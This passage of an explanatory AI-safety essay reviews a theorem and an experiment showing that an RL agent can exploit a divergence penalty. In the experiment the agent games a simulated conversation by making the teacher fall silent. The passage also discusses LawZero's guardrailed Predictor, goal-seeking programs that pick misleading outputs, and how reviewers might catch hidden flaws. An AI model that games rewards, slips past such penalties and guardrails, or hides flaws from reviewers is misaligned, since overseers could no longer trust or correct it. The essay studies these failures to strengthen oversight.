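*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proved that this penalty can fail, because an agent can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the person it imitates. Suppose a person never presses a certain button, but an imitator that is slightly uncertain of this gives pressing it a probability of one in 1,000. An agent that also presses the button one time in 1,000 has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does what the person never would.

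Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that might be producing the person's behaviour. It gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for every extra bit of length, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The proof works as follows:

1. Take any program that the imitator uses to predict the person.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever earns a nearly maximal reward.
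3. Let D be the number of extra bits this takes. They have to describe the event, the reward and a way of searching for good actions. The second program then starts with at least 2⁻ᴰ times the weight of the first.
4. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favour the first.
5. When the event happens, at least a 2⁻ᴰ share of the imitator's total weight predicts reward-seeking behaviour. An agent can then adopt that behaviour completely, at a total divergence of about D bits.

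This limit doesn't depend on how safe the person is or how long the agent continues afterwards. A limit of 10 nats is about 14 bits. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

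To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they used Mixtral-8x7B, a pre-trained language model, to simulate conversations between a teacher and a student. An agent controlled the teacher and earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive. Its total divergence budget was either 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to make the teacher stop talking. The student then gave empty replies too, which the scoring model rated as neutral, earning the agent half the maximum reward. After that, the predictor assigned high probability to continued silence, so maintaining it used almost no more of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same with less success. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly ignored a student saying things like "I didn't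 want to bother you".

GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the original predictor's teacher to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was as common as in shorter ones with 10 nats and more common with 20, although the average divergence per token was lower. A reviewer should therefore look at a chain's total divergence, not its average per step.

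The experiment was small, and the harm in it was minor. It confirms that an agent can easily push a predictor into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. It doesn't confirm the theorem's assumption that the best ways of earning reward are simple, because silence wasn't simple as a result of being the best strategy. The theorem also describes an ideal imitator that nobody can build, though Cohen and colleagues think more careful predictors might come to resemble it.

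For a chain, the theorem matters most when somebody optimises the answers. Without selection, an ordinary predictor would follow the reward-seeking program rarely, in proportion to the program's small weight, but a user who searches hard for high-scoring answers could make that program's answers common. The chain's conditions may make this worse because they often describe discoveries that have never happened, and an imitator's data constrains it least in new situations.

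Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of programs that still seem plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three programs give an action probabilities of 2%, 1% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the set contains the true description of the person, any agent within a certain divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the person.

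Nobody knows how to build a good approximation of this imitator, and it might refuse to act whenever the programs disagreed. In theory it asks for help less often as it learns, but a chain is meant to explore unfamiliar situations, where it would ask most often.

No known published reply refutes the theorem. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) put the caution in the score instead, training a reward model to give deliberately low estimates so that a language model would gain less by exploiting its mistakes. Removing the divergence penalty made the results much worse with an ordinary reward model but improved them with the pessimistic one, even though the trained model moved far from the original. So a large divergence isn't always harmful, but the reviewer of a chain could rely on this only with a score that was pessimistic about manipulation, and nobody has built one.

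### LawZero's argument about coordinated errors

Another response is to avoid training the predictor to earn rewards at all. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and sets out LawZero's argument for its Predictor. Yoshua Bengio and Michael Cohen worked on both this paper and the 2024 theorem.

The Predictor's ideal answer is the probability that Bayes' rule would give from a fixed set of data, and its loss measures how far its answers are from this ideal. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer.

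The argument then has three steps:

1. Serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. To pursue a harmful plan, the Predictor would have to underestimate the danger of one release after another, in a way that kept the plan going and the guardrail quiet.
2. Predictors with such a pattern are rare. This has to hold even among predictors with about the same loss, since two predictors can be equally inaccurate overall and make very different mistakes.
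3. Training doesn't favour them. Developers never reward, penalise or choose a version of the Predictor because of what its answers cause in the world, so a dangerous pattern could become more common only through an accidental link with something that training does favour.

Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Then:

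probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The proof relies on the overall share of dangerous predictors being a weighted average of the shares at each level of loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that at most one in a billion predictors is dangerous at each level, and that training raises this share at most a thousandfold. Then at most one in a million is dangerous at each level, and so at most one in a million overall, however training moves between levels.

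To show how small R might be, Bengio and colleagues describe a mental-health chatbot with 100 users and 100 safety-critical turns per user. If the guardrail must wrongly approve all 10,000 turns, and a predictor has a 1% chance of making each mistake, the chance of making them all is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure assumes that the mistakes are independent, which the theorem doesn't require. Bengio and colleagues offer it only to give a sense of scale.

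But the argument's strength depends largely on how the mistakes arise. If one predictor in a million had a single flaw that caused all 10,000 mistakes, R would be at least one in a million. Cohen and colleagues' theorem shows how this could happen in an idealised setting, since a short addition to a program can change its behaviour in every later situation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that harmful patterns might not be rare if they happened to coincide with types of error that are common at a given loss. They also expect the loss to penalise large inconsistencies, which would make a broad flaw easier to find.

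Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors from random starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it, because the search might have missed them.

The claim about training depends on LawZero's rule of consequence-invariance. The formal version requires training to treat two predictors alike if they differ only by a swap of futures that were equally likely beforehand. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, partly because of the published forecast. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because its mirror image would steer towards −5. But it could steer towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The rule therefore removes some incentives to influence the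 world but doesn't rule out every form of influence.

Even if the Predictor is perfectly honest, the safety of a chain also depends on the assumption that the releases the guardrail approves are safe in total. Suppose the guardrail allows any release that raises the log-odds of harm by less than 0.02, and each release raises them by 0.01. If these effects add up, 1,000 releases multiply the odds by about 22,000, which raises a one-in-a-million probability of harm to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say that anyone deploying the system must check or assume that this total is acceptable. They suggest giving the whole series of releases a fixed risk budget, and a reviewer might do the same for a chain.

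LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or more capable agents built on top of the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues also leave out attacks through carefully written queries, data chosen to make the ideal answers harmful, and several Predictors that interact. They specify what the step that separates facts from claims has to achieve, but don't provide a finished method for it. The Predictor would also need training from scratch, so the argument doesn't apply to existing language models.

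The argument concerns a predictor whose own errors serve a harmful goal, whereas the plausibility floor limits ordinary conditions because an accurate predictor might attribute a document to a hostile AI. Bengio and colleagues reply that an honest Predictor that believed a hostile AI existed would also expect that AI to cause harm, so the guardrail would withhold the answer. This is an advantage over a predictor that only continues text, but it helps a chain only if the guardrail can foresee what people will do with all the answers together, which may be much harder than judging one answer.

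### When the combining program has a goal

A program that queries a predictor can pursue a goal even if the predictor has none. Suppose a user writes a program to get a committee to approve a project. The program lists 1,000 possible letters, uses the predictor to estimate each one's probability of winning approval, and sends the letter with the highest probability. It then adds the committee's reply to the next set of queries and repeats the process. If misleading letters work best, the program will send them, even though every forecast was honest.

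The important part of this program is the line that chooses the most effective letter. A program that sent a predictor a fixed list of research questions and sorted the answers by subject would have no such line. Both programs might make identical individual queries, so a reviewer has to read the code that connects the queries.

LawZero puts goals in this outer program because people can read code more easily than they can interpret a neural network. Bengio and colleagues require every choice made outside the Predictor to follow explicit criteria that people have audited. These criteria may include, for example, the Predictor's accuracy on fixed data or the estimated harm from an answer. The program may use tools, such as a database search, only to improve the current prediction. If a trained component chooses the tools, its developers should measure its success by the accuracy of the predictions,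 not by effects in the world.

These rules describe an acceptable program but don't prove that every program that follows them is safe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, an earlier proposal by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), included helping people build superintelligent AI among the predictor's uses. A program for that purpose could be very capable, and the 2026 argument leaves its safety to future work.

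A chain is harder to audit when a language model directs it, much as GPT-4o directed the search in Grand and colleagues' system. If developers have trained this coordinating model to get successful results, part of its goal is in its weights, and auditors can't find it by reading the code. Keeping the predictor free of goals then offers much less protection, because the coordinating model selects the queries and which answers to use.

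A simple program can also acquire a harmful goal from the score it uses to select outputs. If it repeatedly revises research proposals and keeps those that readers rate most highly, it is searching for text that earns approval. Yudkowsky expected a similar search to manipulate its own helpers. A person can have the same effect without code by rerunning a chain until its output supports a plan they already favour.

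### Questions to ask about a finished chain

Reading the final answers isn't enough to judge a chain. The reviewer also needs to know how the user obtained them, and what will happen when people use them together:

| Question | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Could each condition have come about without a hostile AI? | A count of how often it occurs when nobody imposes it, and an estimate of the prior odds |
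| How many queries did the user make? | A complete log that includes failed attempts, since risk can grow with every query |
| Which earlier answers did each query contain or reveal? | The full text of every prompt, since the predictor's suspicion can grow as answers return |
| How did the user choose between answers? | The scoring method and the number of candidates at each step, since keeping the best of n at k steps can make a series of answers up to nᵏ times as likely |
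| What is the combining program trying to achieve? | Its source code, and a second run in which it picks at random from the acceptable answers |
| Could the predictor have goals of its own? | Training records that show whether the effects of its answers ever influenced its training |
| Could one flaw have affected many answers? | Repeats of the most important queries on predictors with different training data |
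| Does anybody understand why the result should work? | An explanation that outside experts can reproduce, or a proof that a program has checked |
| What would happen if people used the whole result? | A test of the complete result in isolation, and a forecast of the harm from releasing it |

Some of this evidence is easy to collect, since a user can save every prompt, answer and score from the start. A reviewer should be reluctant to approve a chain without those records, because nobody can reconstruct the discarded answers later. The random run is also easy to interpret. If the chain recommends a plan only when the program selects for high ratings, the recommendation may reflect the ratings more than the plan's merits.

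Judging the whole chain also requires evidence that doesn't exist yet, such as a reliable measure of the prior odds or a test that recognises manipulative answers. Developers have trained most current models well beyond prediction, so training records can't rule out that these models have goals. If the question is open-ended, the complete result may also be impossible to test safely before people depend on it.

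The reviewers' reliability is easier to measure. Somebody could prepare 300 chains, each with a known flaw spread across several answers so that no single answer reveals it, and mix them with ordinary chains. If reviewers caught the flaw in all 300 flawed chains, their true miss rate would probably be below 1% for flaws of the kinds tested. But a hostile AI might hide a kind of flaw that nobody had thought to test.
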